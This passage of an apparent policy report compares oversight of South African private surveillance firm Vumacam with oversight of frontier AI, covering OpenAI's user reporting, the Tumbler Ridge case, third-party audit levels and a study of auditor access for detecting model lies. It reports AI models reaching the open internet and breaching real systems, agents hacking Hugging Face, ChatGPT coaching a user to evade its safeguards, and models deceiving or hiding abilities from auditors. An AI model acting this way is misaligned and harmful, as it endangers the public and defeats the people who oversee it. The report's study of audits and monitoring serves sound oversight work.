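Registration brings Vumacam under PSIRA's inspectors, but lawyers can still argue about how far the Act applies to its software. The Act doesn't mention AI. Its clause on monitoring signals from security equipment fits Vumacam and its customers' control rooms, even when software does most of the monitoring. It fits iSentry less well, because a company that trains the software but doesn't monitor the streets itself might argue that it only supplies a product.

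The bigger gap is that the Act, even for those it covers, requires no test or maximum error rate for the software that selects which pictures an operator sees. The operator must be trained and have no recent conviction for a listed offence. *Comparative view on the use of facial recognition technology by law enforcement*, a recent South African law article, uses Vumacam as one of its cases and examines "function creep", in which a surveillance system expands beyond its original purpose, often without oversight. A company could stay fully registered while this happened, because PSIRA licenses companies and people but does not approve each new use of a camera.

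The police minister could fix this without Parliament changing the Act, by adding a standard for false alerts to the industry's code of conduct. The minister would first have to consult PSIRA's Council, but PSIRA had no Council in May 2026.

### The Information Regulator

The Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) limits what data companies may collect about people, how long they may keep it and what they may use it for. Companies have had to comply since July 2021. The Information Regulator, which enforces the act, can assess a company on its own initiative, order it to stop using data unlawfully and fine it up to R10 million if it disobeys.

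Vumacam has said that it complies with POPIA and that it collects no personal data, because it can't connect footage to anyone's name (TechCentral). The second claim is weak, because POPIA's definition of personal information includes identifying numbers and location. The police can look up a car's owner from its plate, and a neighbour may recognise the car. A month of sightings could show where its driver works, worships and sleeps.

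Responsibility is also divided between Vumacam and its customers. Croock told Mungadze (2019), in *Professor decries Joburg’s private surveillance networks*, that customers have their own obligations under POPIA. If a security company puts an innocent driver on its private list, Vumacam can blame the company, and the company can respond that Vumacam built a list that nobody vets.

POPIA could settle part of this, because it requires a company to get the Regulator's permission before processing information about criminal behaviour on behalf of others. That rule may well cover a shared list of cars linked to crimes, though Vumacam could reply that its customers and the police compile the list themselves. Vumacam told Swart in 2021 that it had asked the Regulator to discuss its standards. The public would learn much more from a formal decision on whether the rule applies than from such a discussion.

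People can also go to court themselves. In 2025, in a case about a neighbour's cameras, a Western Cape court held that systematic camera monitoring of someone's private space can seriously infringe the rights to privacy and dignity, according to ITLawCo's *Insight into Phillips and Another v Bradbury*. A driver tracked on a public road would have a harder argument, and would first have to discover the tracking.

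### A by-law that lasted six months

Johannesburg tried to fill the gap that the JRA had complained about. Its council adopted the *CCTV By-law* on 21 February 2025, and the city published it a week later. Anyone with a camera overlooking public space needed written approval. The by-law also gave officials access to all cameras and control rooms, and required owners to review their cameras every six months and hand over the results on request. A company like Vumacam would have had to renew its approval every year and put up a notice at each new site. Anyone concerned, including people who weren't Vumacam customers, would then have had 28 days to object before the camera went up.

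The drafting was poor. A copy on the city's website still contains the drafters' notes, including two question marks beside the number of hours owners must keep footage. The main provisions set no accuracy standard for plate recognition or behaviour alerts. They also treated a homeowner with a camera on the gate much like a company with thousands of cameras, and required technical plans from both.

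*Joburg approves by-law to regulate CCTV cameras* (Moyo, 2025) reported that Vumacam called the by-law an "important milestone" before it had seen the final text. A week later, the company called the by-law's restrictions unlawful (TechCentral). The by-law allowed camera owners to release footage only to the national or city police. Read literally, this would have stopped Vumacam from supplying its main customers, private security companies. The company also argued that residents would no longer be able to share footage of crimes with one another.

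Three organisations challenged the city's CCTV by-law in court. SAPOA, which represents property owners, argued that the city had not properly published the by-law and that most of the forms it referred to did not exist. The civic group OUTA argued that the by-law violated privacy and property rights, exceeded the city's powers and followed inadequate public consultation (OUTA's *Repeal of City of Johannesburg CCTV bylaw and public participation concerns*). The campaign group AfriForum brought the third case. The city filed no affidavit in its defence against SAPOA. On 2 September 2025, days before the hearing, the council repealed the by-law, and the court ordered the city to pay SAPOA's costs.

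No judge decided whether a South African city may regulate private cameras, so a better-drafted by-law might survive a court challenge. Johannesburg does not appear to have adopted one since. The campaign against the by-law focused mostly on homeowners, but its success also freed the largest commercial network from city inspection.

### Customers who find it hard to leave

Croock said in 2019 that Vumacam's contracts limit what customers may do with the feeds and require an independent third party to audit customers periodically. These audits could catch a control-room worker who tracks a former partner, but they don't cover Vumacam itself, which somebody else would have to check.

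A dissatisfied security company can cancel its subscription, but it would then lose sight of cars its rivals could still follow. Ryan Roseveare, who oversaw the first installations in the suburb of Craighall Park, told the Pulitzer Center's reporters that he couldn't see how a company could protect public space effectively without the cameras. Security companies also have little reason to complain about innocent drivers on the lists, because a mistaken stop doesn't harm them unless it ends in a lawsuit.

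The province is in a stronger position because it could make its agreement conditional on published error rates and an audit of the software. But it has so few cameras of its own that it would struggle to end the agreement. Its e-government department also promotes the network's results alongside the company, so a critical audit would embarrass both.

### Arrests and interceptions

The case for the network relies largely on figures from the company and its partners. Creamer Media reported that over 100 days in 2024, alerts led to 4,104 dispatches, 476 interceptions, 264 impounded vehicles and 104 arrests. Average response times fell from 18–30 minutes to 5–10 minutes.

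The same figures show that about one dispatch in 39 led to an arrest. If every arrest and impoundment followed one of the 476 stops, at least 108 stops ended with neither. Some of those drivers may have received a warning or a fine, and others may have done nothing wrong. Nobody has said how many were innocent or what happened during the stops.

The company and the province also reported that interception rates had improved by 30 percent a month in recent months. The totals suggest a smaller increase. TopAuto's 783 interceptions in the first half of 2024 average 4.3 a day, and the later 476 average 4.8. The two counts may cover different parts of the network, or "rate" may mean the share of alerts that end in a stop.

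Arrests don't show whether crime fell. In Sandton, Johannesburg's main business district, Vumacam credited its cameras with helping to catch 85 people in seven months, but said it didn't know whether courts had convicted any of them. Roseveare says residents of Craighall Park felt safer and believes the cameras deterred crime there, but admits that this would be hard to prove with statistics. A fair test would compare similar suburbs before and after the cameras were installed and check whether crime had moved to neighbouring areas.

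### Who pays and who is watched

Vumacam first put its cameras where customers could afford them, which left Soweto, a large and mostly Black township, without any in 2022. Critics say that wealthy, mostly white residents are paying to watch the poorer, mostly Black people who come into their suburbs to work. Michael Kwet, a visiting fellow at Yale Law School, compares the cameras to the passbooks that Black people had to carry under apartheid, which the state used to control their movements in white areas. Nkosi objects that companies are "monetizing public spaces and public life".

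Jane Duncan, a journalism professor at the University of Johannesburg, told Mungadze that access to such sensitive information should require a warrant, and that selling access made Vumacam a "surveillance network for hire". She wanted the city to consult residents and publish a privacy assessment before the cameras went up. Croock agreed that the city should have had a CCTV policy and said the company had been asking for one since 2017.

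The company rejects the racial criticism much more sharply. In December 2019, it denied that anyone used its system to profile poor Black people as criminals (Mungadze, 2019, *Vumacam defends Joburg smart camera network*). Its spokesperson later called Kwet's comparison an attempt to mislead the public and create fear.

Vumacam can reasonably defend plate recognition against charges of racial bias, because a plate carries no information about race. The lists could still be biased if guards are quicker to report cars with Black drivers. Behaviour alerts are a bigger worry. Software that learns what is normal on a street where residents drive may flag people on foot, and in a wealthy Johannesburg suburb many of those are Black domestic workers, gardeners and job-seekers. Someone then has to decide whether a flagged person looks suspicious. Durban residents who warned one another about groups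 of Black men would not decide neutrally, and operators in a Johannesburg control room may not either.

Records could confirm or refute this suspicion. A researcher could take a few thousand behaviour alerts, note who appeared in each and compare the ones staff escalated with the ones they didn't. Vumacam keeps footage for up to 30 days, so the researcher would need its cooperation or a legal order to save a sample in time.

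Vumacam planned to expand into townships, with more than 1,000 new cameras for underserved areas and other crime hotspots. Bonginkosi Dhlamini, the provincial minister responsible, said communities there had asked for them. People in poor areas suffer badly from crime and have as much reason as anyone to want protection. But they will not be paying Vumacam, so they won't be able to cancel the contract if the guards or the police start stopping the wrong people.

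### Who can look inside and who can punish

Gauteng's government and the police can watch the feeds, but the feeds don't show why the software flags one car and ignores another. They could stop paying, but then they would lose the footage. The JRA could refuse a permit only on grounds related to roadworks. Under the by-law, city officials could have entered a control room and withdrawn a camera's approval, but the grounds for withdrawal were mostly about appearance and physical danger.

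PSIRA and the Information Regulator have the legal authority to inspect Vumacam and to punish it, but neither is known to have used that authority to examine how the company produces its alerts.

A small staff could carry out a first inspection. PSIRA could appoint a software engineer for a single visit to run a few thousand plates with known numbers through the system and count the mistakes. The Information Regulator could sample the private lists and ask each customer why each car was on their list.

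## Which lessons from private security apply to frontier AI?

Vumacam sells security services, so South Africa's security law already covers much of its work. No such law covers OpenAI or Anthropic, so applying the lessons of private security to them requires an argument by analogy. Private security affects people who never bought it, the companies know more about their work than the state does, and the state keeps the power to license and punish them. If all three are also true of frontier AI, similar oversight should work there too.

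The argument also assumes that oversight of private security works. In South Africa, it works fairly well for registration and wages but much less well for violence. Checking a guard's registration is far easier than testing a frontier model, so an arrangement that works for guards may still fail for models. The policing evidence is therefore more useful for ruling out arrangements that fail even for guards than for recommending those that work.

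### How OpenAI polices its users

AI companies most resemble private security in the way they watch and punish their own users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure for ChatGPT. Software scans what users write and how they behave for signs of rule-breaking. Trained staff read what it flags and the surrounding conversation, then decide whether to dismiss the case, refer it for closer study or ban the user. The user can appeal, but only to OpenAI. If the staff find an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police.

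OpenAI writes the rules and enforces them, so in Bayley and Shearing's terms it is both auspice and provider. Some of the people it polices work for governments. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement. In August, OpenAI banned a group of Russian accounts and exposed their influence campaign in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

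OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, compared with fewer than 800 government requests for user data. American law requires online services to report child sexual abuse material that they find, whereas OpenAI has set its own threshold for reporting planned violence.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

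In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. The company banned the account and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but did not because it decided that the activity did not meet its threshold, according to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself.

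OpenAI contacted the RCMP only after the attack. The Republic noted that the public learned of the ban from The Wall Street Journal. In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had not referred the account to police in June because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, because someone may be planning violence without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing. Under the new criteria it would have referred the account. OpenAI also had a system for catching banned users who came back, but it found Van Rootselaar's second account only after her name became public.

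OpenAI acted much like the guard in Shearing and Stenning's account who quietly bans a thief. Its ban didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. A ban protects the company's property, but a user who is planning an attack is just as dangerous after losing an account.

O'Leary dated the work on new criteria to "several months" before the letter, so it probably began before the attack. If OpenAI had re-examined old bans under looser criteria, it might have reported this account in time, but O'Leary mentioned no such review.

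The people suing OpenAI give a different account. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports that British Columbia alleges the review team recommended telling the RCMP and the company's leadership refused. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that other lawsuits blame the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane. OpenAI denies this, and no court has tested the allegations. If they are true, better criteria would not have been enough, because staff responsible for the company's public image could overrule the people who applied them.

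British Columbia asked OpenAI for the chat records, and the company refused. The federal government got a little further by negotiating. Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026) reports that in April the AI minister said Canada's AI safety institute had gained access to all of OpenAI's "protocols" and was writing a report. Protocols describe how staff should decide a case, but checking whether staff followed them requires the records of the case.

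On 3 December, almost ten months after the attack, a federal judge in California ordered those records released to the public on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The order allowed narrow redactions and excluded the conversations about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had given the RCMP's continuing investigation as one reason to keep the records secret, but the judge pointed out that the RCMP had not asked for secrecy.

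### When a report goes wrong

A lower threshold for referrals will probably catch more dangerous people, but it will also expose more harmless people to the police. OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI did not disclose which countries received them, how many led to charges or how the total compared with earlier quarters. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but will choose which figures to include.

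One of OpenAI's referrals led to the arrest of a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic bracelet. His lawyer says he is not guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, the police lacked the replies that could show whether the chatbot had encouraged him.

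When an AI company reports a user to the police, it may be handing over evidence against itself, which gives it a reason to report less than it should or to leave things out. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported that ChatGPT had told Van Rootselaar how to improve an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer. Security companies face this conflict less often, because they don't usually advise the people they are watching.

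### How well the premises hold

Frontier AI affects people who never bought it. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to the shooting, whose complaint does not depend on whether they use ChatGPT.

Operators know more than the state about what is in their records, as the fight over the chat logs shows, but they have less of an advantage in knowing what a model can do. A security company's manager has a good idea of what a guard can do, whereas OpenAI can't foresee everything ChatGPT will do. Britain's AI Security Institute has found faults that developers missed. A duty to hand over records would therefore give a regulator much of what it needs to oversee a security company, but an AI regulator also has to run its own tests.

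The premise about licensing and punishment is the weakest. A South African security company can't lawfully trade without registering with PSIRA, but OpenAI needed no comparable licence to offer ChatGPT in Canada. British Columbia sued OpenAI in a foreign court. OpenAI asked that court to dismiss dozens of earlier claims, arguing that they belonged in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are. When asked about the choice of court, the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had made its decision in the United States.

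British Columbia's premier, David Eby, told reporters that AI companies "cannot be trusted to set their own reporting thresholds", especially when they face no apparent consequences for missing them, according to The Logic. Bill C-34, which the federal government introduced in June, would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require crisis protocols for cases involving violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). It would also create a Digital Safety Commission. Until Canada has such a law, its ministers mostly have to rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In March, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed to give the AI minister a report on the company's new detection systems, according to a statement from the minister carried by CKOM.

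### Where the comparison breaks down

If PSIRA closes one of the thousands of companies it oversees, its customers can hire another. Only a few companies build frontier AI, and OpenAI alone has hundreds of millions of users. A threat to shut OpenAI down is hard to believe, so a regulator would need smaller penalties that it could use, such as a fine or an order to switch off one feature. But a small number of companies is much easier to inspect. An AI regulator could afford several inspectors for each developer, whereas PSIRA has far fewer inspectors than companies.

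Security guards do much the same work from year to year, so an inspection every two years, the recent average for South Africa's regulator, PSIRA, can still reveal a good deal. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that the findings of an AI audit can become misleading within days or weeks. It counts a model as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so on PSIRA's schedule a model could reach the frontier and fall behind it between inspections. The paper recommends that findings expire when the conditions behind them change, and that major releases or serious incidents trigger new reviews.

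A security company does most of its harm near its guards, under one country's law, but an AI company's models can do harm abroad. OpenAI apologised to Australia in September for what its models had done there in June, and named four agencies whose systems they had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). Warnings also cross borders. OpenAI sent its report on the Brazilian farmer to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's justice ministry. A country without good relations with Washington might wait longer for such a warning, or never get it.

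PSIRA can certify guards one by one, and a certified guard is still the same person at work the next day, but a developer can change a model overnight. Even an unchanged model may answer differently when a user rewords a question, while a guard who has refused to let someone in is unlikely to give way because the request is reworded. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fiction.

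A certificate for a model would therefore be much less useful than a guard's licence. It makes more sense to certify the company, including how it tests changes and who can overrule its safety staff. Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover the whole organisation. AI does have one advantage over private security. A company that finds a fault in its model can correct it for every user at once, whereas a security company with 40 badly trained guards has to retrain all 40.

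AI users are also less able to judge the service than private security customers are. A household in Durban can see whether the patrol car came, and can hire another company if it didn't. Someone using ChatGPT can judge whether an answer is quick and pleasant, but often can't tell whether it is correct, and can't see how well OpenAI screens other users. Market pressure could even make the screening worse, because many users would prefer that nobody read their conversations, and a company competing for them has a reason to report fewer people. Their wish for privacy is legitimate, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to warn a school.

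### What any oversight scheme must do

Five requirements still apply despite these differences, but the policing evidence supports some of them much better than others.

- The scheme must answer to people who are not customers. The evidence for this is strong. Researchers working in South Africa, Eswatini and England all found that people whom private security had harmed often had no useful place to complain. An AI scheme should hear from the families in Tumbler Ridge, and also from users who believe that a company wrongly reported them.

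- Somebody must govern the overseer. This too has strong support, though most of it comes from one regulator, PSIRA, and its missing Council. Nothing about that failure was peculiar to guards.

- Rules should follow the function, whoever performs it. Research in several countries has documented the problem well, because victims get lost between the police, security companies and residents' patrols. The evidence for the remedy is only suggestive, since Northern Ireland never gave its Policing Board the wider powers that the Patten commission wanted. In AI, the same duty to report a planned attack would apply to a developer, to another company that builds a chatbot on its model and to a contractor that reviews the conversations.

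- Oversight must reach what companies do in-house. Here the policing evidence is suggestive, because it relies heavily on Nouveau's study of one business and the security company it hired. AI itself provides better evidence. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were still in testing, so an overseer that examined only released products would have missed them. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include models that companies use internally.

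- The overseer's money must not depend on the goodwill of the companies it regulates. The policing evidence for this is only suggestive as well. PSIRA lives on fees from its industry, but there is little sign that it spared a company to protect its income, and with thousands of companies paying, no single one matters much. If five AI developers shared the cost of a regulator equally, any one of them could hold back a fifth of its budget.

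## What do third-party auditors of frontier AI check, and what access do they need?

Certifying a company instead of a model requires someone to inspect how the company works. Governments can send their own staff, but even Britain has only a hundred or so people who could do it. The main alternative is a third-party audit, in which a body that is neither the company nor its customer checks the company's systems, practices and claims against a standard. Accountants have long audited the books of listed companies this way, and outsiders have begun to do parts of the same job at AI companies.

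### An audit from start to finish

Suppose a developer is testing models in 1,000 sealed environments, sets of computers that should have no outside connection. It claims that none of these models can reach the internet.

The auditor and the developer first agree on the scope, meaning the models, environments and months that the audit covers. A badly chosen scope can make an audit worthless even if everyone is honest. For example, if the scope leaves out environments built by a careless contractor, the auditor will miss the contractor's mistakes.

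The auditor also needs a standard to judge against, which may come from a law, an industry norm or the developer's own policy. A policy requiring staff to block all outgoing connections and confirm the block before each test is easy to audit, because two auditors looking at the same environment would agree on whether staff had complied. They might well disagree if the policy only promised "appropriate safeguards".

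The auditor then gathers evidence by reading configuration files, comparing them with network logs, interviewing the engineers and trying to connect to the internet from inside 60 of the 1,000 environments, picked at random. If 50 of the 1,000 are faulty, the sample has only about a 4 percent chance of missing them all. If five are faulty, that chance rises to 73 percent. An auditor who finds no faults can therefore say that they are rare, but can't confirm the developer's claim that there are none.

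If two of the 60 environments do let traffic out, the claim is false. The auditor then has to work out why traffic got out and whether any model used the connection. The developer gets a chance to correct factual errors before the auditor writes the report. The report should state the scope, the methods and how confident the auditor is. Months later the auditor returns to test the repaired environments and some new ones. Without that visit, the only evidence of the repair would be the developer's word, as it was for the council committee in the invented camera case.

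In cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner, a misconfiguration connected Anthropic's Claude models to the open internet, and the models got into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company found three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did. In August 2026, while assembling transcripts for METR, an American non-profit that assesses frontier AI, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

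Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as serious. The fourth incident came to light before METR had examined anything. The company discovered that its records were incomplete just because it had to hand over complete ones. Anthropic used Claude to read the 9.2 million transcripts, so a careful auditor would recheck a sample with a different tool.

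### Evaluations are only part of the evidence

Most outside tests of a model are evaluations, though people often call any such test an audit. An evaluation measures what a model does under set conditions. It is complete once the tester has a result, such as the model completing 30 of 100 hacking tasks.

An auditor would use that result to check a claim, for instance that the model can't give serious help to an amateur hacker. Besides the score, the auditor would need to know whether the tester had the same version that customers use, whether the developer ran the test several times and reported the lowest score, and whether the developer did what it had promised to do if the score was high. An evaluator can work well without entering the developer's offices, but an auditor needs access to the company's records and employees to answer these questions.

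Evaluations also tend to come too late. Developers usually publish them when they release a model, although their own staff may have been using it for months. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that examined the AI agents working inside those companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers four weeks. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) wrote that repeating such company-wide assessments at intervals looked much more promising for this kind of risk than assessing a single model on its release.

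### How the argument over access began

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which helped frame the current debate, Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation with the few that existed for algorithms. They found that AI policy had neglected the role of third parties, and warned that audits were unlikely to make anyone accountable without institutions designed to support them, including rules on who may audit and what auditors may see.

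Casper and others argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than black-box access, which only lets them send a model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, auditors can also inspect the model's internal workings and retrain it slightly to see whether dangerous abilities that the developer had suppressed come back. Casper and others wanted auditors to have this and "outside-the-box" access to training data, documents and the results of the developer's own tests.

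Developers have good reasons to resist giving auditors more access. A rival with enough access to a model can copy some of its abilities, and a thief who obtains its weights has a full copy. Even ordinary paid API access can leak training data or help people bypass safeguards. Since 2024, the dispute has therefore been over how much access a given audit needs.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues, a group of more than 40 people, made the fullest proposal in January 2026. Several work for METR and other organisations that assess AI, and these organisations would gain work or access if companies adopted the proposal.

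The proposed auditors would check whether a company's claims are true and compare its practices with its own policies, regulations and industry best practice. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to chatbots. Auditors would examine the company's models, computers and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one part of a company thoroughly and wrongly assumes the result applies to the whole company. For example, a model may refuse every dangerous request in a test while the company stores the model's file on a poorly protected server.

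Such an audit requires far more than access to the model. The auditor might need to see training records, minutes of meetings where executives approved a release, and figures on how the company divides its computing power. The computing figures could reveal a large training run that the company had not mentioned. To protect secrets, only a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarise it for them.

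Not every audit can go this deep, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence an audit can give. They range from an audit of one system over a limited time to continuous checking that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The claim about sealed test environments can illustrate what each level would add.

- At AAL-1, the auditor examines a particular system for a limited period and relies heavily on what the company provides. The developer might supply a list of environments and the auditor would test some of them. A good result would support the claim for those environments, provided that the list was honest. Brundage and colleagues describe this level as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the starting point for all frontier AI.

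- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, depends less on the company's statements and considers risks across the organisation. The auditor might draw up the list of environments from purchasing and network records, and ask the engineers who can override a block. The proposal makes this the near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.

- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted and looks at the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks. That might mean checking the network records themselves against equipment that the developer's engineers can't alter.

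- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter, such as a second set of test computers that no record mentions. This would take continuous monitoring, because a company could otherwise behave well only while the auditor was there.

Nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels, for technical and organisational reasons. The proposal therefore offers much less protection against a dishonest company than against a careless one. At AAL-1, a developer that wanted to hide a fault could leave it off the list.

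Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, to audit AI companies, because they don't trust companies to check themselves and don't want to rely entirely on governments having the expertise, staff and speed. They also propose a form of meta-regulation, in which a non-profit "auditor of auditors" would accredit the auditors and could revoke the accreditation of bad ones. The government would have final approval of its standards. They model this body on the board that has overseen the auditors of American listed companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s.

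### Measuring what access is worth

The proposal assumes that more access gives more confidence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how far that is true.

One study simulated thousands of audits, with a small neural network called a probe as the auditor. The study varied how much of three resources the probe had and measured how well it did.

The first resource was access. A neural network works through its input in stages called layers, and its hidden layers hold intermediate results as lists of numbers. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the raw score behind the answer, which indicates how confident the model was, and further levels added the hidden layers one by one, starting with the layer nearest the answer. The second resource was data, meaning the number of questions for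 which the probe could use the model's answers. The third was computing power, which Goyal and colleagues measured by the probe's size in parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. They ran each combination 64 times with different random settings and reported the best run for some results and the average for others.

#### Unequal treatment

The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. If a model approves 60 percent of men's loan applications and 45 percent of women's, the gap is 15 percentage points. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, deliberately making some fairer and others less fair. Each model took five numbers as input and gave a yes or no. The probe had to estimate a model's gap from between 4 and 100 of its answers.

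For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of answers cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, using a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and access to the model's internals cut it by only 1 to 3 points.

This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone. In the loan example, an auditor who counted approvals for 50 men and 50 women would typically misjudge the gap by about 10 percentage points. With 1,000 of each, the typical error falls to about 2 points. An auditor of a hiring or lending system who has to choose between more answers and access to the model's internals should generally ask for more answers first.

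#### Doctored answers

In the second task, the company might cheat by sending back the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. A lender could hide discrimination this way, by answering an auditor's question about a female applicant with the result for a similar man. Goyal and colleagues trained another 1,500 small models and had the probe judge whether each answer was honest.

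The probe's score is how often it rates a doctored answer as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A probe that saw only yes-or-no answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or how many answers it saw. On average, access to the raw score added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the answer added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the layer between them added almost nothing. Together, these raised the average to about 0.69, a clear improvement but far from proof of fraud.

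The layer nearest the input probably helped because it still contains some information about what the model was actually given. Adding data helped up to about 100 questions per model, and using a larger probe rarely helped.

#### Lies

The third task used real language models, namely Mistral (24 billion parameters), Gemma (27 billion), Llama (70 billion) and Qwen (72 billion). Other researchers had asked these models whether various statements were true and instructed them to deceive the user in some conversations. A reply counted as a lie if the model gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right. The probe read the question and the reply but not the instruction.

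Giving the probe access to one hidden layer, the one nearest the reply, raised its score by 0.13 on average. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Increasing the number of transcripts from 100 to 3,000 added about 0.17 for a probe without access to hidden layers, but only about 0.06 for a probe with access to at least one. With one layer and 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.98. Making the probe 25 times larger never added more than 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

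The probe scored 0.91 on Gemma and 0.78 on Mistral when it had only the reply text, and full access raised those scores by 0.08 and 0.21. A law that set the level of access based on experiments with Gemma would therefore give Mistral's auditors too little.

Goyal and colleagues also tried the probes on kinds of lies they had not been trained to detect. In one, a model pretended not to know something because the user had revealed a harmful purpose. In another, similar pressure led it to choose a different answer than it gave in neutral conditions. With full access and all the data, the probes' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On the changed answers, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Probes that could see hidden layers usually did slightly worse with more training data.

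The probes had probably learned to recognise when a model was following an instruction to lie. Auditors worry most about models that deceive people without being told to, and a score of 0.98 on models instructed to lie is weak evidence that a probe would detect uninstructed deception.

### When one resource can replace another

In the lie detection task, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers scored 0.90, while an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one layer scored 0.92. Access to the layer slightly more than made up for having one-thirtieth of the data. A company that refused to reveal the layer could offer the extra transcripts instead, and the auditor would do almost as well. Goyal and colleagues hope that companies and auditors can use such trade-offs to negotiate, and they want regulators to specify access, data and computing power together for each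 kind of audit.

When a company doctored its answers, an auditor who saw only yes or no gained nothing by asking more questions, because the company could falsify every answer in the same way. More data can make up for less access if the answers contain the information the auditor wants and the auditor has reason to trust them. Fairness audits of an honest company meet both conditions. An audit meant to catch a dishonest company needs evidence that is harder to fake, which the higher assurance levels are meant to provide.

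Auditors also need access from the start to answer some questions. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed.

These simulations leave out much of a real audit. The first two tasks used models with five inputs, and the third used a benchmark with the lies already labelled, which a real auditor would not have. The experiments did not include reading memos or interviewing engineers, and the questions were fixed in advance, whereas a human auditor can follow up on a strange answer. A better-designed probe might also do more with the same resources, so the scores are a lower bound on what each combination can achieve.

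Goyal and colleagues measured only the size of the auditor's own probe, not the computing power needed to run a frontier model many times, so their results don't contradict the British institute's warning about tests that use little computing power.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's work at Anthropic gives a better idea of what outsiders can learn in practice. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had at the time. One section deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic bases its case on eight claims, including that the models probably have no strong abilities that they are hiding, that severe misalignment the company doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misalignment.

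METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and they put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there was one.

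Why the risk is low matters more than the verdict itself, because the verdict soon goes out of date. If good monitoring keeps the risk low, the next model may be safe too. But if the risk is low because the current model can't do much damage, the conclusion could fail as soon as Anthropic trains a better one.

The internal version contained examples that the public version left out, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But METR couldn't test the monitoring, for instance by having a model misbehave on purpose to see whether anyone noticed. The review had a narrow scope and relied on one piece of evidence, which Anthropic had written.

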